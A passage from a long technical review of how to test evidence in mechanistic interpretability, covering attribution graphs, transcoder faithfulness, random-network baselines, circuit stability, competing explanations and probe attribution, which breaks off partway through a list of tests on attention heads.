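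Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that the inputs to each node sum to one. If $\tilde A$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence of each node on each other node, over paths of every length, is

$$B = \tilde A + \tilde A^2 + \tilde A^3 + \dots = (I - \tilde A)^{-1} - I.$$

By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from what remains in the graph, with error terms and deleted nodes counting as unexplained. For a prompt in which the model completes a made-up acronym, they report:

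| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

In the last step, people read the texts on which each feature is most active, label the feature by hand, and group features that play the same part on this prompt. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts, and the researchers merged them because all that mattered there was that the word starts with D. The published diagrams show these groups, often only the interesting ones. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much of the behaviour such diagrams explain. The completeness scores describe the larger graphs from which the diagrams are drawn.

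### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Haiku. One of its prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might derive Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph shows both a two-step route and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate a group labelled "say a capital". The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups then both activate "say Austin", which raises the logit of "Austin".

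To test the graph, the researchers set groups of features to negative multiples of their normal values in the real model. They had fixed the labels and groups beforehand. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model produced words that were not capitals.

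The researchers then ran the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland and found a matching graph with "California" in place of "Texas". When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

These results differ in how much they add to the graph. Suppressing "Dallas" was almost certain to weaken "Texas", because with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next is calculated with the same arithmetic that defines the edge. Ameisen and colleagues point this out, and say that the real test is whether the later effects follow. The Sacramento result is much stronger evidence, because damage to the model could easily have removed "Austin" but was very unlikely to produce the capital of the state that the researchers had inserted.

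Even so, the swap does not measure how much of the normal answer goes through "Texas" and how much through the shortcut. The researchers chose the strength of the edit, and they often had to push features well beyond their usual range before the output changed. In other case studies, they tried an edit at several layers and kept the one with the largest effect. Readers need to know the strength, the layers and how many settings the researchers tried.

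Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are the successes, which they describe as existence proofs drawn from a biased sample.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked the method more systematically on the 18-layer model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. They then compared how the local replacement model and the real model respond to the same disturbance. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so an edge between neighbouring layers is more reliable than a long chain.

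### Frozen attention and how to trace it

Freezing the attention patterns keeps the graph linear, but the graph then can't explain why a head attended where it did. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not how the model picked out that word, which is the interesting question. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this made their graphs essentially useless. The same problem affects multiple-choice questions, where the graph shows that the answer "B" came from the letter B in the prompt, but not how the model chose between the options.

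Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. A head's attention score compares the residual stream at two positions, and each of these is approximately a sum of features. If $u_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $\alpha_f$ its activation at the position the head attends from, and $\beta_g$ the activation of feature $g$ at the position it attends to, the score before softmax is, up to a constant factor,

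$$\sum_f \sum_g \alpha_f\, \beta_g\, \left(u_f W_Q W_K^{\top} u_g^{\top}\right) + \text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

A head's attention score for a position is a sum with one term for each pair of features, so an analyst can list the pairs that made the head attend to that position. A second calculation shows how much of each edge in the graph was carried by each head.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried the answer attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers weakened the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only in these heads' attention computation. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and guessed common names for aunts. The researchers had to edit 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the remaining heads. This suggests that other heads normally compensate,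 as the backup heads do in GPT-2.

Their most surprising case was a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. The researchers expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. The features on "banana" were similar whether the question said yellow or red, so the original type of graph could not have shown the difference. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' attention changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads seemed to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

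This method also has drawbacks. A chain of heads can link two distant features in a huge number of ways, so Kamath and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. These edges have to pass through the real MLPs, which makes them nonlinear again and more specific to the prompt. The calculation also explains a head's score at only one position, whereas softmax makes the head's attention to each position depend on the scores at all of them. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because the other positions scored low, and analysts still have to look for such effects by hand. In the multiple-choice example, "correct answer" features led the heads to attend to option B, but error nodes hid much of how the model computed those features.

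Later tools describe heads over many texts instead of one prompt. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) expresses a head's computation as readable rules, in which a particular pair of input features raises or lowers an output feature. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool that shows what a head does across the full range of a model's data. Both can help check whether a head's role on one prompt is typical.

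### Labels that depend on the reader and the dictionary

An edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" is only as informative as those two labels. Arithmetic is one of the few areas where analysts can check labels thoroughly. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. The plots showed that they had made many mistakes when labelling features from sample texts. For example, they had mislabelled a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" as a feature for sums ending in 5. They expect labels to be worse for subjects such as refusal, where there is no complete set of inputs to check them against.

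The interpretability company Goodfire found a similar problem when it replicated the method on GPT-2 small. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder whose replacement model reached 59% token accuracy. The task was to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and earlier researchers had already worked out much of the mechanism by hand. Many of the features resembled the known neurons, so the method works outside Anthropic and on an openly available model. But a label based on sample texts would have misdescribed what one of the most influential features did in this task. The texts suggested that it detects the later of two years, while in the output it mainly promoted years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year.

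Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt and suggests that averaging over many prompts might give a cleaner match to the known circuit. Some of the features worked only for a narrow range of starting years, so they were more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison.

The number of features in the transcoder, called its dictionary size, also affects what analysts find. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say during" feature. No feature was active on all 12, and the features became more specific as the dictionary grew. A general feature can also develop gaps when specific ones take over some of its cases, leaving something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". Leask and colleagues (2025) reported that larger sparse autoencoders contain features that smaller ones lack, so neither size provides a definitive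 list of the model's concepts.

Grouping related features by hand hides some of this but requires more human judgement. Researchers have proposed "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, as a more principled solution. Neither approach shows whether a readable feature reflects anything the model learned, since researchers have also found readable features in untrained networks.

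The claim "the model has no feature for X" applies only to one dictionary of one size. The report should give that size, and sample texts for any feature whose label supports a finding.

### What one graph leaves out

A graph describes one prompt, and a similar prompt may activate other features. The Haiku study tested its account of rhyming on more than one poem. When Haiku wrote a second line to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. In 25 randomly chosen poems, Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for a different final word at the line break, and the line ended with that word in 70% of cases. One of the successes listed for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the scoring may have been lenient. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks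 features for some words.

Studying the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt, does not easily avoid the limitation. Millions of features share one residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them and never be active together. Ameisen and colleagues found that this was true of a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights. They found the weights much easier to interpret when they looked only at features active on addition problems.

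The graphs also show only active features, although an answer can depend on inactive ones. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for well-known people suppress them. When the model makes up an answer about someone, a full explanation has to cover why the "can't answer" features were off, but the graph omits them because they were inactive. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

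Error nodes are another gap, which tends to be widest on unusual inputs. In one test, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for password-stealing software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Auditors are especially interested in such inputs. Developers have begun to use these graphs in release assessments, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding no problem this way should only modestly reduce concern that a model is dangerous, because the method could easily miss a problem.

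### Transcoders that compute the answer another way

A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output, but it can compute that output differently from the MLP. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example, using a network that returns the absolute value of each number in a list separately. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned this correctly. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder developed a single feature that activated on this whole input and produced the memorised answer. Training favoured this feature because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three, although the network itself treats that input like any other.

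Attribution graphs built from cross-layer transcoders can omit steps in a network's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a two-layer network with a known algorithm. The network takes four inputs and determines whether the first two differ and the last two also differ. Its first layer compares each pair, and its second layer combines the results. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, so a graph based on it would show one step where the network takes two.

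The sparsity penalty explains this as well. It increases when another feature activates, but very little when an active feature writes to more layers. The toy network probably exaggerates the problem, because a lookup table is unusually easy to learn with only 16 possible inputs. Google's Gemma 2 2B provides indirect evidence of the problem. Features in the first two layers supplied nearly all the contributions to the output with a cross-layer transcoder, while the contributions were spread evenly over the layers with per-layer transcoders. But the two sets of transcoders came from different projects, and nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma.

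This bias tends to delete intermediate steps, so even if it is common in large models, the "Texas" step is unlikely to be an artefact of it. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin would be more doubtful, since a transcoder that skips steps could create such an edge by itself. For the same reason, a graph with no intermediate steps would be poor evidence that a model memorised its answer.

Olah tested a possible remedy on his toy example by penalising the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original network's during training. A layer's Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the absolute-value network, each output depends only on its own input, but the memorising feature makes each of the first three outputs depend on all three inputs. The penalty removed the memorising feature. He calls this result preliminary and notes that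 a transcoder might learn to satisfy the penalty without becoming faithful.

Analysts can already draw the same graph with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders and check whether the steps agree. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on one H100 processor, and that training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B takes about 3,800 hours. Agreement would not prove that the steps are real, because both kinds of transcoder can memorise. If a step appears with only one kind, it needs to be tested with an intervention on the real model before a report relies on it.

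## Baselines, stability and rival explanations

Redrawing an attribution graph with another kind of transcoder checks for only one weakness of that method. Other checks apply to any evidence in an interpretability report, whether a probe score, a labelled feature or a circuit. An analyst can ask whether the method would also produce a finding in a network with nothing to find, whether the finding recurs on a different sample of prompts, and whether another explanation fits equally well.

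### Methods that find something in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. A scan contains thousands of measurements, and an analyst who tests them all without correcting for the number of tests will find some that look significant by chance.

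*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It proposes running each method on a network that cannot contain the mechanism in question, usually one with the same architecture and random weights. The researchers tried this on a BERT with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in its activations correlated significantly with sentiment, though the researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests. A probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

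The comparison can be made into a formal test. Let $T$ be the method's score on the trained model, such as a probe's accuracy, and let $T_1, \dots, T_B$ be its scores on $B$ randomised copies. The estimated p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}.$$

If the trained model beats all 20 random copies, $\hat p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The researchers tested probes for three properties on a trained BERT and on 100 random copies of it. Linear probes predicted sentiment far better than guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. Even a random network gives each word a consistent vector, so the average over a sentence still reflects which words it contains, and this is probably enough to recognise many positive reviews. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the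 random copies.

The last test was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open model. The random copies kept the trained word embeddings, which already explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained model's final layers did better by about 25 standard deviations. This supports the claim that the trained layers add to what the embeddings contain.

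A probe that scores no better on a trained network than on a random one may still be reading real information. The result only means that training the network is not needed to explain the score. The choice of baseline also matters. The paper lists random rotations of the activations as an option that takes little compute. A rotation mixes neurons together, so it can test a claim about individual neurons, but it is useless for an ordinary linear probe, which can learn a rotated direction and score exactly the same. Control tasks for probes randomise the labels instead of the network.

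Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder with a common automated method. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of the feature. The model then uses this description to judge whether the words highlighted in other passages activate the feature.

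Features from random models scored nearly as well as features from trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores were near chance only in a control where each word received a new random vector every time it appeared. Features from random models tended to respond to one word or a few, such as "tasks" or "small", which made them easy to describe. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these features were also easy to describe.

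The result from Heap and colleagues means that a high average score for feature descriptions is not evidence that the features reflect anything the model learned. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. The result matters much less for features that analysts have tested by intervention, such as the "Texas" features in Haiku, because a random model doesn't answer "Austin" in the first place.

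### Resampling the data

A finding can beat a random baseline and still depend on the particular prompts used. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much automatically discovered circuits change with the data. They studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement and "greater-than", in which the model completes a year with a later one.

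For each model and task, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, with some prompts appearing several times and others not at all. They reran the whole search on each dataset, using variants of attribution patching that score edges. To compare two circuits with edge sets $E_1$ and $E_2$, they used the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit:

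$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}.$$

If two circuits have 20 edges each and share 15, they have 25 different edges between them, so their Jaccard index is 15/25, or 0.6. The researchers also repeated the search on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
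|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Newly generated datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The rows are not fully comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, and circuits for that task had high errors in at least one model.

Part of the instability comes from the model and part from the method. When the researchers patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, an edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average. With attribution patching, the variation was often larger than the average. Circuits were also less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, which suggests that they may be even less stable in larger models, although the study tested no model above roughly a billion parameters.

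The search settings also mattered. On the greater-than task, two settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges in the instruction-trained Llama model, with errors of 0.19 and 0.20. The circuits' Jaccard index was 0.086, which corresponds to three shared edges. The difference in size explains some of this low overlap, because the index would have been only 10/28, or 0.36, if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

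Méloux and colleagues suggest a mean Jaccard index of at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples as a minimum for calling a circuit stable, though they call this threshold tentative. Two circuits of 20 edges would have to share at least 18 to reach it. Very small circuits have more trouble meeting it, since two circuits of six edges that share five score only 0.71. The index counts every edge equally, so a circuit can score badly if its core edges recur but the others vary. Listing how often each edge recurs would reveal such a core.

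Many of the circuits in the study were also poor explanations. On the indirect-object task, the circuits for the instruction-trained Llama model had 3 to 12 edges, and their outputs differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts. The study is therefore strong evidence that an automated search can return an unstable circuit, but weaker evidence about circuits that analysts have tested by hand. A stable result can also be wrong. Devbunova's probe, which classified text as a test because it was laid out like a benchmark question, would probably have given the same result on every resample.

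### Rewording the prompt

Rewording a prompt can also change the features that analysts read from an autoencoder or transcoder. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) searched for rewordings that would change the 20 most active features in five families of open models. In one example, replacing words with synonyms changed the dominant features from ones about culturing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture.

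Replacing a single word gave an average Jaccard index across layers of 0.37 to 0.79, depending on the model and the type of dictionary. Having a language model rephrase the whole sentence gave 0.13 to 0.54, or roughly 5 to 14 shared features out of 20. These rewordings were meant to be disruptive, so ordinary paraphrases should change the features less.

The fault may lie in the model rather than in the features. GPT-2 changed its own prediction of the next word for 21% of the single-word replacements. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured how closely the dictionary tracks the model. They call a transcoder $\mathrm{TC}$ $\delta$-equivalent to an MLP on a set $\mathcal{H}$ of activations if

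$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H},$$

which means that no number in the output is off by more than $\delta$. For an autoencoder, the comparison is between the activation and its reconstruction. A verifier, a program that computes the range of possible outputs for a whole region of inputs, can prove such a bound for every point in the region, whereas testing examples can only find violations.

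The guarantee depends on the choice of $\mathcal{H}$. Current verifiers cannot track a set of reworded prompts through a whole language model, so the researchers built a separate region at each layer around the activations of the rewordings they had. Each bound applies only to one layer and the region built there. In GPT-2, the bounds became looser in later layers. Retraining the autoencoder for layer 6 reduced the bound by about 90%, but only two or three of the top 20 features provably survived rewording, probably because the model itself is fragile.

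A small $\delta$ also doesn't establish that the features are the right ones. Two autoencoders with different features could both satisfy the same bound.

### When several explanations fit

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out every rival. An earlier study, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the usual criteria for circuits single out one explanation. The researchers trained tiny networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation instead of searching for one.

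One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. They found an average of 536 such interpretations per sub-network.

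They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. To check a match, they copied a neuron's activation from one input into the network's run on another and made the corresponding change in the algorithm. Interchange accuracy is the share of cases in which the network and the algorithm then gave the same output. They tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

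As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations (interpreted circuits) rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on more functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions.

The counts include some rival explanations that differ very little. For one XOR network, the researchers list four matching algorithms, two of which use the same neurons and differ only in labelling. In one, a neuron is labelled as computing "both inputs are 1", and in the other, it is labelled as computing the opposite. The researchers also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. An auditor may not care about either difference, but one who plans to remove a behaviour by disabling some neurons needs to know whether other neurons duplicate them.

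*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of such duplication. A network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes $A$ and $B$, and its output is $Y = A \lor B$, which is 1 if either node is 1. If an analyst ablates either node by setting it to zero, the other still gives the right output. The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ are therefore all perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which to choose, because $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ are the same size and play identical roles.

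If the analyst sets $A$ to 1 when $X = 0$, the network outputs 1. The circuit $\{B\}$ omits $A$ and wrongly predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out $\{A\}$ in the same way, so only $\{A, B\}$ passes both tests. The completeness test for the indirect-object circuit works on the same principle.

The analyst in this example knows which interventions will distinguish the rival explanations. With a language model, analysts usually don't know this, and nobody can list all the circuits to see how many fit. The problem also occurs outside XOR. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. But their results don't clearly predict what happens in language models, which are much larger than these networks but also perform many more tasks.

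If the purpose is to predict the model's behaviour on certain prompts, any circuit that does so reliably is good enough, even if there are rival explanations. A report that calls its circuit "the mechanism" makes a stronger claim and needs evidence against the rivals. Without that evidence, it should say that either pathway is sufficient, or list the circuits that fit the results.

### Tests on models with a known mechanism

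Researchers can also test a method on a model whose mechanism they already know. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to implement known circuits. ACDC, which tests edges by removing them one at a time and keeps those that matter, identified the true circuits substantially better than subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. An improved form of attribution patching, which averages gradients over several steps, did about as well as ACDC. This helps analysts who lack the compute for exact patching.

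Each of these models runs a single algorithm, whereas a language model runs many at once. A method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a commercial model, but success on them is much weaker evidence that it will. Researchers have extended the idea to larger models by planting a hidden objective and asking auditors to find it.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods on four tasks and five models. Attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep were best at finding circuits. The benchmark scores these methods by faithfulness across a range of circuit sizes, so a high rank doesn't mean a method recovered the true mechanism.

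A separate part of MIB tests whether methods can locate a variable that the task requires. Distributed alignment search did best. It learns a direction in the activations whose value can be swapped between prompts with the expected effect on the output. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. Comparing autoencoders with alignment search is somewhat uneven, since only alignment search learns from examples of the variable, but the result is a reason not to assume that a labelled feature is the best place to intervene.

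*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on MIB. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both improved circuit discovery, so measuring stability can help find better circuits as well as evaluate them. More flexible, nonlinear methods did much better at locating variables. This gain needs to be compared with a random baseline, because *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a proof that sufficiently flexible methods of this kind can match an algorithm to a random network.

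Using faithfulness to choose between circuits is risky. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how close its output probabilities were to the model's, then measured how often the circuit gave the model's answer on new prompts (or, on the greater-than task, a valid year). A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness does worse on the new prompts.

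Faithfulness was tested without a search method, on candidate circuits made by swapping components in and out of published ones. The table gives the percentage of pairs of these edited circuits that faithfulness misranked under each type of ablation.

| Task | Resample ablation (%) | Mean ablation (%) | Zero ablation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
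| Python documentation | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

The test on new prompts always used resample ablation, so some disagreement with the other two types is expected. Under resample ablation, the wrongly preferred circuit was on average only 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points worse, and some of these differences may be noise because there were only 100 test prompts. Under zero ablation, the average loss on greater-than was 25.5 points, which is far too large to be noise.

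The researchers also compared the known circuits of ten InterpBench models with edited versions. Faithfulness misranked at most 9.3% of these pairs under resample ablation, with average losses of at most 0.34 points, but up to 77.2% under zero ablation. The choice of ablation can therefore determine whether faithfulness ranks the known circuit above an edited one.

Circuits from real search methods were harder to rank than the edited ones. Even with resample ablation, faithfulness misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs on the four tasks in the table, where the circuits came from ACDC, two forms of attribution patching and a version of subnetwork probing. Geng and colleagues suspect that ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, which favours circuits that happen to work well with the replacement values. When they restored some of the original signals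 in 100 misranked pairs they had selected, the ranking reversed in 96. An analyst choosing between two circuits with similar faithfulness should therefore compare their outputs on new prompts, under more than one type of ablation.

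## Where the kinds of evidence agree and where they conflict

Baselines and resampling check one method at a time. Analysts can also check a claim with a second kind of evidence. For example, they can find components whose activations reflect a concept, then use those components to steer the model. When the two results agree, they support the claim more strongly than either does alone. When they conflict, one may be wrong, but often the experiments measured different things.

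### Heads that encode a relation and heads that drive the answer

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) looked for attention heads that handle relations between words. For example, given "hot → cold" and "big → small", the model should complete "clean →" with "dirty". They tested seven relations, including opposites, synonyms and past tenses, on four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each relation appeared in three formats: open questions in English, open questions involving another language, and multiple choice.

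They ranked the heads in two ways. For the causal ranking, they used activation patching. They scrambled the examples so they no longer showed a relation ("house → cold", "eagle → small"), inserted one head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. For the other ranking, they only observed the model. They compared a head's outputs on every pair of prompts and calculated how well the similarity of the outputs matched whether the prompts shared a relation. A head ranks high if its output on an English question about opposites resembles its output on a multiple-choice question about opposites.

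In all four models, the two rankings had no top-five heads in common and shared at most four of their top 20. The rankings are still somewhat related. In Llama 3.1 8B, their top 100s shared 28 heads, while two random sets of 100 from the model's 1,024 heads would share about ten. But an analyst who reports "the heads that represent relations" will name different heads depending on which test they used.

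The researchers then steered the models with both sets. They summed the outputs of the top causal heads to get a "function vector", and those of the top observational heads to get a "concept vector". They added each vector to the residual stream in prompts that gave three examples of one relation followed by two examples of English–French translation. Without steering, the models tend to continue with translation; for the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows which answers gained most from vectors for "opposite".

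| Format the vector came from | Function vector (percentage points) | Concept vector (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions, French | French words for "sweet" +31 and +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector reproduced the format it came from as well as the relation, while the concept vector had nearly the same effect whatever the format. The observational and interventional evidence agree about the concept vector's heads. The researchers had selected these heads without intervening on the model, and the heads' outputs then pushed the model towards the relation they seemed to encode.

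The agreement has limits. When the formats matched, the concept vector usually had a smaller effect than the function vector, and the reported results use the steering strength and number of heads that worked best for each model. The concept vector did very little when the prompt contained no examples. The researchers concluded that it can strengthen a relation already present in the prompt but can't introduce one.

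That limit may also explain why patching missed the concept heads. The patching test only restored heads in scrambled prompts, so a head could score well only if restoring it alone brought the relation back. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, restoring several heads had almost no effect, although corrupting them had a considerable one. Corrupting the concept heads in intact prompts would show whether they behave the same way. Opiełka and colleagues leave open whether these heads detect the relation for the causal heads to act on, or form a backup that the model rarely needs.

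### Tracing what produces a probe's score

A probe shows that a property is decodable but not how the model came to encode it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, addressed this by combining probes with attribution graphs. An ordinary attribution graph traces the features that raised the logit of the next token. They traced the features that raised a probe's score instead. If $\theta$ is the probe's direction and $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the quantity to explain is

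$$S = \theta \cdot x_\ell.$$

The rest of the method stays the same, including the cross-layer transcoder that replaces the MLPs. The change is useful when a model represents something internally that doesn't appear in its output. For example, given a news report that quotes a toxic message, a model might output "removed" as the next word. An ordinary graph would show what led to the word "removed", while the new one would show how the model's activations came to represent toxicity.

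The researchers trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, mainly on Gemma-2-2B. For each prompt, they drew one graph for the probe and one for the next token, at the layer where the probe's average score rose most steeply. They then removed the features that appeared in only one graph, or in both, and measured the probe's score and how often the next token changed.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Tokens changed (%) | Truthfulness score | Tokens changed (%) |
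|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0 | 41.9 | 0 |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0 | 29.8 | 25 |
| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100 | 41.8 | 100 |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38 | 2.9 | 67 |

The table supports a weaker conclusion than the one Palit and colleagues draw, that a model encodes a concept and produces its output through separable mechanisms. They formed each exclusive group by leaving out every feature that appeared in the other graph, so some of the separation comes from how they chose the groups. The shared features matter a lot to both outcomes, especially for truthfulness, where removing them nearly eliminated the probe's score and changed two-thirds of the tokens. The test also covers only one token, and a model that encodes toxicity could produce the same next word but respond differently a sentence later.

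The results were less clear in a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. Removing the probe-only features left the truthfulness score unchanged, and removing the shared features raised the toxicity score instead of lowering it.

The researchers also found that they could predict a probe's accuracy at each layer from the shape of the graphs. Their predictions used 35 measurements of each graph, such as how far a few features dominate it, and had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the actual accuracy. Accurate probes tended to have graphs in which a few features had most of the influence. The correlation may be somewhat high because the researchers tested on individual held-out layers, and the neighbouring layers in the training data are likely to have similar graphs and accuracy.

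In an interpretability report, such a graph is mainly useful for finding out what a probe responds to. If the features that feed a deception probe respond to quotation marks, the analyst has found a confound that a high AUROC would hide.

### A stress test for claims about attention heads

Analysts often assign a role to an attention head because several kinds of evidence agree. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether that agreement is enough. If a head carries the instruction "add", copying its activation into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

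He studied instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on five types of question: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers such as odd or even, dates, and clock times. He collected four kinds of evidence:

1. **Necessity.** He set a head's output to zero and measured the fall in the log-probability of the right answer. A head qualified if its removal hurt one type of question more than any other.
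2. **Decodability.** He trained simple probes to predict the type of question from the heads' activations.
3. **Repair.** After ablating a head, he restored its normal activation either at the prompt's tokens or at the answer's tokens, and measured how much of the damage disappeared.
4. **Transfer.** He copied a head's activation from a source prompt into a target prompt that asked for a different computation, and measured whether the model moved towards the source prompt's answer.

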